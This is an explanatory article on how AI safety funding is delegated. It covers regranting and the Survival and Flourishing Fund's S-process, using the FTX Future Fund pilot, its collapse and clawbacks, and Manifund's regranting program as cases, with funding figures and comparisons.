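# Regranting and the S-process: schemes that spread AI safety funding decisions across many people

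## Who decides how AI safety money is spent, and what does delegation change?

Regranting and the S-process are two ways of giving away charitable money in which a donor lets several outside people, rather than the staff of one organisation, choose the projects. Donors have used both to fund AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. In regranting, each person, called a regrantor, gets a budget of someone else's money to grant at their own discretion, subject to light checks. The S-process, short for "simulation process", is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) method for turning the numerical judgments of several part-time evaluators, called recommenders, into grants.

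SFF has worked this way since 2019. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, tried regranting in the months before the collapse. Manifund, a website where people post funding proposals in public, has run a regranting program every year since 2023. All three are small compared with the usual arrangement, in which a central funder's own staff decide where a large pool of money goes.

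### What the money buys, and who gives it

Small AI safety grants cover travel, a career change, an independent researcher's living costs or the first months of a new organisation, while large ones fund whole laboratories. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend).

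Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna recalled that the couple helped create a separate project instead of hiring their own foundation staff. The central funder therefore also involves delegation, but to one institution with its own management and its own standard for what is worth funding. Regranting and the S-process spread the decision over people who answer to no common boss.

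The figures below for Coefficient and SFF come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which compares the field's funders, including Manifund itself. The count of Manifund's regrants comes from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The averages are calculated by simple division.

| | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Manifund regrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 total | $409M | $34.3M | $2.0M (spring 2025 to spring 2026) |
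| Number of grants | 232 | 88 | 331 (all years) |
| Average grant | $1.8M | $390,000 | $15,000 |
| 2026 | about $1B expected | $63.6M in the Main Round | $2M hoped for |

The $409 million in the Coefficient column is Manifund's sum of the public lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, gave a lower figure in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). She reported $351 million committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), up from $168 million in 2024, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. The two totals are based on different definitions of the field, and the public lists omit some large grants, including the one to Resolution. Oehlsen didn't give a number of grants, so the count of 232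 relies on Manifund's reading of the lists.

SFF's total also covers causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share of the 2025 money at about $29 million. The fairest comparison for that year is therefore $351 million to $29 million, or about 12 to 1. The ratio of $351 million to Manifund's regrants is about 175 to 1.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now expects to distribute $63.64 million in its 2026 Main Round alone, up from an estimate of $14–28 million, and three smaller rounds have yet to report. On that figure, which includes some non-AI causes, Coefficient is about 16 times as large as SFF. Under SFF's earlier plan to distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), Coefficient would have been 25 to 50 times as large.

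Much of the increase came from Moskovitz, whose household also funds Coefficient. SFF's 2025 round had one Funder, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the 2026 Main Round, the year's largest delegated round, Tallinn gave $34.10 million and Moskovitz gave $29.03 million, close to half the total, by Manifund's account. Because different people now decide how some of the same household's money is spent, the round is an unusually clean case of what delegation might change.

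The 2025 column of Manifund's table adds up to roughly $566 million, of which Coefficient accounts for 72% and SFF and the Manifund regrants together for between 6 and 7%. These shares are rough because some money appears in two rows and Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses. The targets for 2026 imply a smaller Coefficient share, about 54%, mostly because the OpenAI Foundation (a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI) and Longview Philanthropy (an adviser to wealthy donors) expect to give $250 million and $200 million. Both of these funders have their own staff, and the share for delegated schemes stays near 6%, even counting Lightcone Commons, a new system modelled on the S-process that expects to move about $45 million in its first round.

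### Four ways of deciding

| Way of deciding | Who finds the projects | Who can say no | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff choose (Coefficient Giving) | Staff, through calls for proposals, renewals and headhunting | The grantmaker on the case, and usually one colleague who must sign off | Mostly Good Ventures |
| A panel judges an open call (Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2026) | Applicants put themselves forward | The fund's managers | Donors to the fund |
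| Individuals get budgets (FTX Future Fund, Manifund) | Regrantors, often through people they know | The regrantor, then the host organisation on a few grounds | Donors who supply the budgets |
| Recommenders' judgments are pooled (SFF) | Applicants put themselves forward | Gatekeepers at the start, Funders at the end | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |

Coefficient's staff look for projects to fund as well as choosing among proposals. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on its AI grants, described three sources of projects in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026): proposals that arrive, renewals for existing grantees, and organisations that staff decide should exist and then find a founder for. His team has moved towards the third, and closed a call for proposals to make room for it.

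The Long-Term Future Fund was the longest-running open call in the field. It belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. According to Manifund, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. It closed in August 2026, and its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, has a full-time team and typically grants $10,000–150,000. Open calls can be very selective. In 2026, a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications.

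With a regranting budget, the person who finds a project also approves its funding. Manifund (2025) gave its regrantors budgets of $100,000 or more for early grants of $5,000–50,000, and each can approve grants alone. The host still does a final check, which at the FTX Future Fund chiefly covered downside risk (the chance that a grant does harm), conflicts of interest and the legal limits on a charity's spending.

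SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and their evaluation, while the donors decide where their money goes. Recommenders normally consider an application only if it has received a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant that also guarantees a place in the next round. About 40 people have budgets for these grants, and any one of them can qualify an application by funding it. The S-process then combines the judgments of twelve recommenders, and the Funders make the final decisions.

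Regrantors therefore take over both finding and judging projects from the funder, while SFF recommenders in the S-process mostly judge projects whose teams were willing to fill in a long form.

Regranting and the S-process also differ greatly in speed. Manifund has said it can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender from that year's round put the wait between SFF's deadline and its decisions at five months, although Speculation Grants reach some applicants much sooner. A central funder can also move quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute twelve days after the first conversation.

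### Agendas, range and counterfactual grants

A research agenda is a line of work defined by a shared problem and a shared approach. In interpretability, for example, researchers examine the inside of a trained neural network to find out what it is computing. Agent foundations researchers use mathematics to study what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. People in both may share a fear about advanced AI but doubt that the other group's work will help, and a funder can side with either.

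The range of funded agendas means how many agendas receive money and how evenly the money is spread among them. If one of ten agendas gets $91 million and the other nine get $1 million each, the count is ten. But one divided by the sum of the squared shares, a measure economists use for market concentration, is about 1.2, because one agenda has nearly all the money. With an equal split, it would be exactly 10.

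Small schemes can do much more to increase the number of agendas funded than to spread money evenly among them. If Manifund's entire $2 million went to agendas that nobody else would fund, those agendas would still receive less than half a percent of the field's money. But that money could determine whether a handful of researchers can work on the problem.

A grant is counterfactual if the project would otherwise have gone without money, or would not have had it in time. Grantmakers call the opposite case "funging" and worry about it. If Good Ventures is ready to fill an organisation's whole budget, a donation from somebody else only reduces what Good Ventures pays, and the real effect is whatever Good Ventures does with the savings. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender, says that other recommenders paid too little attention to this. It adds that Good Ventures is often happy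 for more flexible donors to skip such organisations and support good projects that Good Ventures does not fund.

A grant can be counterfactual without widening the range of research agendas that get funded. If a regrantor funds a fortieth interpretability project that nobody else would have supported, the grant is counterfactual but adds no new agenda.

### Three claims for delegation

People who favour delegation tend to conflate three arguments: outsiders know of projects that the central funder doesn't, they have time that it lacks, and they judge projects differently. Any of these could be true without the others, and each would affect the list of grants differently.

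When the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced its regranting program, it wrote that "large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities". It wanted regrantors with their own networks and expertise, and preferred people without easy access to funds over the movement's best-known names.

If regrantors know of good projects that the central funder doesn't, their grants should go to people the funder has not met, such as newcomers or researchers in distant cities and disciplines. The research topics need not be unusual. The funder should like these projects once it hears of them, so it should later fund many of the grantees itself.

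Timaeus, a small research organisation, fits this pattern fairly well. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents it as a success: four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023 to get started, and it later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million. Coefficient was funding the merged organisation under its leader, Geoffrey Irving, so the grant is only indirect evidence that Coefficient came to favour Timaeus. Still, it suggests that the regrantors funded Timaeus early, rather than that they backed something the centre disliked.

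The FTX fund told regrantors that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that other effective altruist funders already supported. This rule would put unfamiliar names on the list of grantees whether or not the regrantors knew anything special, so those names are weaker evidence of special knowledge.

Coefficient's Oehlsen named staff time as the main thing that keeps the central funder from doing more. Muehlhauser, also of Coefficient, expected a new grantmaker to move over $30 million in the first year, and wrote that with one fewer hire, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Small grants make little sense at that pace, because moving $30 million would take about 2,000 grants of the average Manifund size.

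If central funders are mainly limited by time, delegated grants should be small, quick and early, and mostly similar to those the central funders already make. Many recipients would be waiting for a central funder's decision or seeking less than its minimum grant. Manifund says Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000. Delegation's advantage should shrink if central funders hire more staff or become willing to make small grants.

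One reader of Muehlhauser's post, who has served as an SFF recommender, was not persuaded. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions to such groups after a month or two of evaluation. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that SFF is doing harm if choosing these grants takes rare skill.

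Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can still have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient. Its next dollar may do some good, but less than Coefficient requires. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or it may be waiting for Coefficient's staff to review it. Only the last two reasons are about time. Hiring more staff at Coefficient can't give an organisation an independent donor, and whether to fund one below Coefficient's bar is a question of judgment.

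Part-time decision-makers also run short of time. According to one recommender, SFF told its 2026 recommenders to expect 30 hours of work and asked them to spend one hour glancing over 150–200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The recommender doubted having read any application in full. SFF's team replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide the rest, which makes the workload more manageable but still leaves limited time.

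One argument for spreading funding decisions across many people is that informed people disagree about which work matters, and a single institution, however well staffed, will keep making the same choices. *SFF is very suboptimal* says the S-process is attractive because several people with different perspectives each get to fund what looks best to them.

If the judgment claim is right, some delegated money should go to projects that the centre examined and rejected, or would reject with full information. The claims about knowledge and time don't imply this. Better knowledge can bring a neglected agenda to the centre's attention, and more time can clear its backlog, but the centre would approve of the projects funded as a result.

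Different grants do not always come from different opinions, though. Aidan O'Gara makes grants at Longview and also became a Manifund regrantor in 2025. Manifund invited him because as a regrantor he could move faster, make smaller grants, and fund work that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. The same person can therefore make different grants at different institutions. This may affect the range of agendas funded as much as adding another person would, but a scheme that recruits outsiders for their opinions would miss this effect.

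Funders can also disagree because one knows less than the other. Muehlhauser said that he knew specific things that made him doubt some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same choices. The SFF recommender partly agreed, complaining that evaluators lack information that professional grantmakers have about particular organisations. When SFF makes a grant that Coefficient refused, the two may disagree about what research is worth doing, or Coefficient may know something that SFF doesn't. Readers can't tell which from the published amount.

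## How did the FTX Future Fund's regranting program work, and what did it find?

For a few months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave away one donor's money in three ways: through regrantors, through an open call for applications, and through its own staff, who funded projects they had found themselves. The staff then compared the results. The fund also said what it would have done on its own, which is one way to tell whether regrantors have better knowledge than the funder or just a different opinion.

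Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, supplied most of the fund's money. According to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Five people ran it, led by Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. A team that small would have struggled to choose so many grants alone.

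### From a recommendation to a grant

*The Future Fund's regranting program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced the scheme on 28 February 2022, when the fund had already invited 21 people to try it out. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund widened the scheme to more than 100 regrantors in early April. Their budgets ran from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more people near the bottom of the range than near the top. It also reports that the fund set aside over $100 million for a trial lasting until the end of September.

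A regrantor came up with the grant, handled all communication with the grantee and sent the fund a recommendation. The fund's staff started by assuming they would approve it, and checked mainly for potential harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the surrounding community. They usually answered within 72 hours, and the fund then paid the grantee.

The grant to Braden Leach best shows the benefit of this speed. Leach was a law student at Berkeley who had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. A regrantor came across the paper, wrote to him and recommended that the fund pay him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours. Leach had an offer pending from a law firm, and the quick answer let him choose biosecurity instead.

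The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later gave money to projects that a regrantor had initially funded. Staff could also increase a regrantor's budget if they wanted more grants like the ones that regrantor had made. These incentives suit a program meant to find projects early that the fund will later want to support, but are less suited to one meant to back projects the staff disagree with, because the pay tied to later funding went only to regrantors whose choices the staff came to share.

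Alongside the regrantors, the fund signed up more than 50 "grant recommenders", whose role differed from that of SFF's recommenders. They had no budget but suggested grants on a short form, and the staff gave their suggestions some deference. The fund assigned people to versions of the program partly at random, because Beckstead and colleagues wanted to try out several versions and thought that some randomness would reduce quarrels over who had a budget.

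Comparing regrantors, who had their own budgets, with grant recommenders, who didn't, could have been a real experiment. If the two groups were otherwise similar, any difference in the projects they brought in would probably have been due to the budgets. The comparison would have shown whether people search harder, or take more risks, when the decision is theirs. But Beckstead and colleagues gave no separate results for the grant recommenders, and they didn't say how much of the assignment they had left to chance.

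### What the first $31 million paid for

By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, less than a third of the money set aside. The figures below come from Beckstead and colleagues, who rounded most amounts to the nearest million. The averages and percentages are simple division, so they are approximate. (The open call's total appears as $26 million in one part of the progress report and $27 million in another.)

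| To mid-June 2022 | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31M | $27M | $73M |
| Average | $185,000 | $390,000 | $2.9M |
| Under $50,000 | 110, for $2M | 6, for under $1M | 3, for under $1M |
| $500,000 or more | 11, for $23M | 14, for $15M | 16, for $71M |
| AI | 60, for $11M | 15, for $5M | 1, for $5M |
| AI share of money | 35% | 19% | 7% |
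| Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe | 11, for $1M | 16, for $12M | 3, for $18M |

Most regrants were small. The 110 grants under $50,000 averaged about $18,000, and more than 20 of them paid university students $3,000 to $20,000 for a summer of research or study, mostly in AI safety. Larger grants included up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning safety for up to 100 students, and up to $250,000 to rerun a well-known survey that asks AI researchers when they expect machines to outperform people.

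However, eleven regrants of $500,000 or more made up about three quarters of the total. If each had a single regrantor behind it, at most 11 people directed $23 million of the $31 million. Over half of the regrantors had made no grants, while some very active ones had used up their budgets and received more. Many regrantors had held a budget for only about ten weeks by then, and some may have started making grants later. Still, far fewer than 100 people were making grants in the program's first months.

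The largest regrant that Beckstead and colleagues listed was $5 million to Ought, a non-profit that was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought argued that it is safer to build AI systems around steps that people can follow, because people may be able to check those steps even if they can't judge the final output of a very capable system.

Ought received about 16% of all the regranted money and 45% of the part that went to AI. Giving that much to one research agenda limited how evenly the program could spread its AI money. With a 45% share in one agenda, the concentration measure from the previous section can't be higher than about five, however finely regrantors divided the remaining $6 million.

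The Ought grant also accounts for much of the difference in AI shares, but not all of it. Without it, AI's share of the regranted money drops from 35% to about 23%. The largest AI grant the fund named from the open call was $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for alignment theory, and without it the open call's AI share is about 14%. The staff made only one AI grant themselves, so without it their share is zero. Regrantors therefore put a larger share of their money into AI than the staff did through the open call or their own grants, with or without the largest AI grants.

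The staff didn't necessarily care less about AI. Their largest grants included $15 million to Longview, for its own grantmaking, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The fund classified the second grant as effective altruism, although some of the students in those groups go on to work on AI. The regrantors favoured AI but gave only about 3% of their money to biosecurity, compared with 44% of the open call's. This may be partly because one person can start studying AI safety with $10,000 and a laptop, while a vaccine trial or a new kind of protective mask needs far more money. The fund's choice of regrantors probably mattered too.

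The 60 AI regrants include student stipends, prize competitions and surveys as well as research, so they can't be counted as 60 research projects, let alone 60 research agendas.

### The open call as a comparison

The fund had opened a three-week call for applications on the day it announced the regranting program. It advertised widely, published lists of projects it would like to see and kept the form short. It received more than 1,700 applications, and its staff funded 69 of them, or 4%.

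The staff found the call so tiring because they spent much of their time debating borderline applications. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. About 20% scored six or more, and the fund eventually supported 18% of those, or roughly 61 grants. Nearly nine in ten of the funded projects had therefore scored at least six from the first reviewer. The staff could quickly reject most applications and approve the most obvious ones, but the whole exercise still took about twice as long as they had hoped.

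The fund estimated that regranting used less than half as much staff time per dollar as its open call. One reader of the progress report asked about a related claim, that the staff's other activities produced over twice as much value per hour as the open call. The reader wanted to know whether this included the hours regrantors put in, and nobody answered in the published discussion. Regranting may therefore have saved staff time partly by shifting work from five employees to a hundred part-time regrantors, whom the fund also had to pay. The same reader pointed out that an open call probably takes more time from applicants, including the 96% who get nothing.

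The open call also did worse than regranting at finding new people. The staff had hoped that technology founders sympathetic to the fund's aims would come forward to start new projects. Few did, and most of the interesting applications came from people already working on the fund's causes or in the effective altruism movement. Beckstead and colleagues considered this a failure of their original idea.

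Readers of the progress report thought it could have said more about the deadline. Three weeks is a short time for someone with a full-time job and no ties to effective altruism to write a serious proposal. One reader, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and knew people in the movement, only heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. The call did turn up some new people. The staff named Levine's application as a notable find in AI alignment and were pleased with several in biosecurity. A longer call seems likely to have found more, though it would probably have taken even more staff time.

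### Did regrantors find projects, or disagree about them?

The Future Fund's staff were more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. They thought a majority of the regrants were opportunities they wouldn't have known about by default, but they also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion much extra weight.

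At face value, this supports the claim that outsiders know of projects the funder doesn't, but gives much less support to the claim that they judge projects differently. The staff were willing to fund most of the projects regrantors brought them but hadn't known about them. If regrantors had mainly backed ideas the staff thought mistaken, the 80% would have been much lower.

However, "a majority" refers to the number of grants, while 80% refers to dollars. The 110 smallest grants make up 65% of the number but only about 6% of the money, so small grants alone could account for the first finding and large ones for the second. The remaining 20%, which the staff wouldn't readily have spent themselves, comes to about $6 million. That could be two or three large grants, or it could be every grant under $50,000 plus a couple of dozen medium-sized ones, in which case the staff had doubts about well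 over 100 of the 168. The second possibility is consistent with the published numbers but seems unlikely, because the staff also described the regrants as about as good as their other grants. Regrantors and staff therefore probably agreed on most of the money, but it is much less certain that they agreed on most of the projects.

The program's rules also made both findings more likely. The FTX Future Fund was reluctant to support the movement's usual grantees, which steered regrantors towards unfamiliar ones from the start. The staff made agreement between regrantors and the fund more likely by choosing the regrantors and tying some of the regrantors' pay to whether the fund would later support the same projects. This gave regrantors a reason to consider what Beckstead would like.

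Other funders could also have supported projects that the Future Fund had not heard of. One commenter on the progress report encouraged people who wanted to build skills in AI safety to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which wanted such applications and had more capacity to assess them than many individual regrantors. Some of the students who received summer stipends could perhaps have got the same money there. The Leach grant is better evidence that regranting made a difference, because there was a deadline and the regrantor initiated the grant.

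These findings are the fund's assessment of itself, made less than four months after the pilot began. No outsider rated the grants, and the fund had no comparison group of similar unfunded projects. The staff said it was too early to tell whether the new projects were any good or whether the money had been wasted, and that some grants might look poor in retrospect. They also thought their screening might have stopped some worthwhile grants where they were unsure about the risks. The staff had designed both regranting and the open call, so their willingness to describe the open call as disappointing is some reason to trust their praise for regranting.

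The staff said very little about range. They liked that regranting covered for their own blind spots and encouraged a wider range of viewpoints among funders. The 80% figure fits poorly with the point about viewpoints, but it fits better with ordinary blind spots, where a funder has not met the right people.

### The collapse and the missing review

The staff planned to review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically in October 2022, after the trial ended. In June they guessed that the program should probably continue in some form. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Fortune (2022) reported that the whole team had resigned the day before, though Reuters dates their announcement to the 11th. The team wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised, and they condemned any deception by FTX's leaders.

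That ended the program, and the team seems never to have published its review or any results from the random assignment. The *Future Fund* wiki entry on the EA Forum, where the fund made its announcements, cites the June progress report and the resignation letter but nothing later from the fund. The staff had about six weeks between the end of the trial and their resignation, so they may have begun the work privately.

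The last detailed figures are from mid-June and cover well under half of the main trial. The final total is also unclear, because the wiki entry lists around $100 million in grants from the fund, less than the $132 million the fund itself reported in June.

A reader of the June report had already suggested three ways to measure more. The fund could score applications and later compare projects just above the funding line with those just below it. It could use the randomness in who became a regrantor to learn which kinds of grantmaker make better grants, much as economists study the random assignment of judges to court cases. Or it could approve some grants at random. All three would require someone to assess the projects a few years later, including those the fund had turned down. With the staff gone and the fund's website deleted, nobody had the records, the money or much reason to do it.

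### What happened to the grantees

The first to suffer were people whose approved grants the fund hadn't yet paid. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a Future Fund grant of $158,000 to cover his fees and living costs. The money hadn't arrived by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February after asking to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year. He had applied to the fund, so the grant may not have come through a regrantor, but a regrant would have been no safer. Reuters counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of over $100,000 each.

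Grantees who had already received their money might have to give it back. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the estate (the body that collects what is left for the creditors) can try to recover certain payments made before the bankruptcy, which is known as a clawback. Payments from the 90 days before the bankruptcy are the easiest to recover, which for FTX meant those made from mid-August 2022 onwards. Claims for fraudulent transfers are harder to prove but reach back two years, which covers every grant the fund made.

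In February 2023 FTX's new management asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and said it might sue those who didn't. The request didn't mention the Future Fund by name. One student with a grant of over $150,000 was trying to pay it back when Reuters spoke to them, but others decided to wait.

According to Fortune (2023), the estate's lawyers alleged in a lawsuit against Bankman-Fried and other former executives that the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent body, received money directly from bank accounts that held customers' funds. They also called the foundation's projects "frequently misguided and sometimes dystopian", but they were arguing a case, so their opinion is weak evidence of the projects' quality. The allegation about the accounts mattered more to grantees because it tied their grants to money that customers wanted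 back.

In 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner, Robert Cleary, to review the investigations into FTX. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) describes how the estate's lawyers handled more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX companies. They pursued the largest first and concluded that the smallest were probably not worth the cost of recovering. Without going to court, they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits. That is more than $1 million each on average, so most of the money probably came from large gifts.

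Most regrants were far below that size, and their recipients may have escaped for that reason, though they couldn't have known it at the time. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post that reproduced Cleary's findings for other grantees, mentioned many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters. Its author didn't know how small a donation had to be for the lawyers not to pursue it.

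Large organisations had lawyers and other donors to turn to. Habryka reported in *Habryka's quick takes* that the American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, had asked the court to approve a settlement of $22.5 million, which was everything it had received from FTX in 2022. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. If he was right, the field's main funder paid for part of the failure of a rival that had set out to test other ways of giving. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on catastrophic risks, also settled and returned all its FTX funds.

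Not everyone settled. Lever (2024), in *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*, reported that a Berkeley non-profit had asked the court to dismiss the estate's attempt to recover $5 million in donations. For most grantees, the risk of a claim ended in November 2024, when the estate's filing deadline passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, another forum post, said that the estate appeared not to have sought an extension, and that recipients should be safe if they hadn't been sued or signed an agreement to extend the time. A grantee in New Zealand replied that he wouldn't be completely sure until his own country's six-year limit had passed, although he doubted that anyone would hire lawyers there over a small grant. After the deadline, another grantee gave the whole sum to charities for the global poor.

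### Many deciders, one donor

The Future Fund spread its decisions over more than 100 people, but its money came mainly from one man. When his company failed, regrants, open-call grants and staff-led grants all stopped on the same day. Having many people decide protects against one person's bad judgment about projects, but not against the donor losing the money or the money turning out to belong to someone else.

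Regranting probably made this risk worse for the people it was best at finding. The fund had asked for newcomers, first projects and organisations without the usual backers. Such recipients are the least likely to have been funded otherwise, and for the same reason the least likely to have savings, a lawyer or a second funder. An established organisation that loses a donor can turn to another.

The fund's checks wouldn't have helped either, because they were about where the money was going. At least one prospective grantee, the research website Our World in Data, looked at where it came from. It had applied to the fund and received an offer, but its trustees turned the money down after their own checks, its founder told Fortune (2022). A student with a $10,000 stipend has no board of trustees to do this, and could hardly have examined a cryptocurrency exchange's accounts.

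The simplest protection is to have more than one donor or to pay grants in full on approval. Paying early would have saved Kettnaker's first year at Cambridge but also exposed him to a clawback. SFF's largest round has had two donors since Moskovitz joined Tallinn in 2026.

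## How does Manifund's regranting work, and where has the money gone?

Manifund revived the Future Fund's model within a year of the collapse. In May 2023 its staff met an anonymous donor, whom they call "D", who liked how the Future Fund had worked and wanted to fund a group of regrantors. Manifund had already set up a charity and a website for an experiment with prizes, so it could start quickly.

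Manifund changed two of the Future Fund's rules. It publishes every grant, with the names of the regrantor and grantee, the amount and the reasons, and its regrantors in 2023 were volunteers. When Manifund announced the program, Austin Chen, who co-runs Manifund, wrote that he suspected the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad to outsiders.

### One small grant from start to finish

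In 2024, Gavin Leech asked for at least $8,000 to update a survey of AI safety research he had co-written the year before, or up to $17,000 for a more polished version. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training program for safety researchers, quickly gave him $9,000 between them. Richardson, a Manifund staff member, describes the grant in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review of Manifund's grants.

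Regrantors can seek out projects themselves instead of waiting for proposals to appear on Manifund's site. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, about his first year in the role, Joel Becker guessed that regrantors had come across most of the funded projects outside the site. He had persuaded three of his eight grantees to ask for money.

Manifund expects regrantors to explain each grant in writing. Some explanations discuss the team, the plan and the risks at length, while others are short. Ethan Perez of Anthropic, for example, wrote a two-sentence comment on his $100,000 grant to Forethought, a group that studies how society should handle the arrival of very capable AI. If a project is too sensitive to describe in public, Manifund sends it to other funders, so its list of grants leaves out confidential work.

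Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal, legitimate and in line with the charity's mission. They can refuse a grant for any reason, though they say they mostly defer to the regrantor. Once they approve it, the money goes into the grantee's account on the site, and the grantee withdraws it.

Other people can add money at any point, because the proposal and the regrantors' reasons stay online. Austin Chen mentioned Leech's project in a forum post, and an employee of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) saw it there. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 and other donors gave $12,000. Manifund has since written that Open Philanthropy paid for "the rest" of the project, but its $5,000 was about a fifth of the final $26,000. The employee gave the $5,000 figure in a comment on Chen's post, which also said Leech had already raised about $10,000.

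Leech published the new survey on the forum LessWrong in December 2024, and it got about half as many votes there as the first one. He never made the polished version, and the spare money went towards the 2025 edition. Richardson would still have made the grant knowing all this, but Nanda, who had helped pay for it, was less sure.

### Paying people who aren't charities

Many of the projects regrantors like best are hard for an ordinary donor to fund. Wealthy Americans often give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend gifts. Most of these funds give only to established charities, so a researcher who needs three months' rent has to find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that will receive the money for them.

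Manifund is a registered charity, so it can take the donation, handle the grant agreement and pay the researcher itself. The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs his own grants program, paid out the first round himself and concluded that "sending money is terrible". He had Manifund handle later rounds.

Regrantors can also invest in companies or lend to them, and any proceeds go back into the regrantor's account for new grants. Jueyan Zhang, who runs an AI safety fund called AISTOF, has used Manifund to invest $400,000 in one company and $350,000 in another, and to lend $400,000 to a third. Manifund generally won't pay for political campaigns or lobbying, and it asks large donors for an extra 5% to cover its costs.

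### Who supplied the money

The table excludes the public's direct donations to projects on the site. The 2024 total is approximate because it is the $5.1 million that Manifund had recorded by July 2026 minus the totals for the other two cycles.

| Cycle | Source of the money | Regrantors | Starting budgets | Regranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "D", $1.5M; SFF, about $0.4M | 16 | Up to $400,000 for five people, about $50,000 for eleven | About $1.9M |
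| 2024 to spring 2025 | Not named, probably "D" again | Not stated | Not stated | About $1.2M |
| Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | $2.25M raised, donors not named | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.0M |
| 2026 plan | Outside donors and some regrantors | 10–15, or 35 with more money | $50,000–200,000 | $2M minimum, $5M target |

D chose the five people with large budgets in 2023. Manifund's staff thought the program needed more regrantors, so they chose eleven others and funded their smaller budgets mainly with a grant from SFF. SFF had delegated the choice of grantees to recommenders, so decisions about this money were delegated twice.

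The regrantors with small budgets supported 41 grants with a total of $400,000, while the five with large budgets supported 15 with $1.4 million. Manifund says D had picked well-known, very busy people for the large budgets, and a $400,000 budget wasn't enough to make them set aside much time. The exception was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who made nine grants and got a bigger budget as a result.

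Much of the large regrantors' money was still unspent a couple of weeks before the end of the year. Three of them then recommended so many grants that the money ran out, and Manifund turned down two that it would normally have approved. It admitted that the best opportunities were unlikely to have all turned up in December.

The 2024 cycle is harder to reconstruct. Manifund said that all of D's money had gone out by the end of 2023 and that D was open to giving more. Three of the five large regrantors later made grants of $250,000, $200,000 and $100,000, so they must have received more money, most likely from D. These grants make up nearly half of the cycle's total. Richardson judged all three a poor fit for regranting, partly because the organisations behind the projects were already established.

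In its *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023), Manifund asked Open Philanthropy for $5 million and offered to help it "decentralize funding to other decisionmakers". The pitch failed, as did one to Lightspeed Grants, another funder in the field. There is no public sign that a central funder has ever paid for the regrantors' budgets, but one may have, since Manifund hasn't named D or the donors behind the 2025 cycle.

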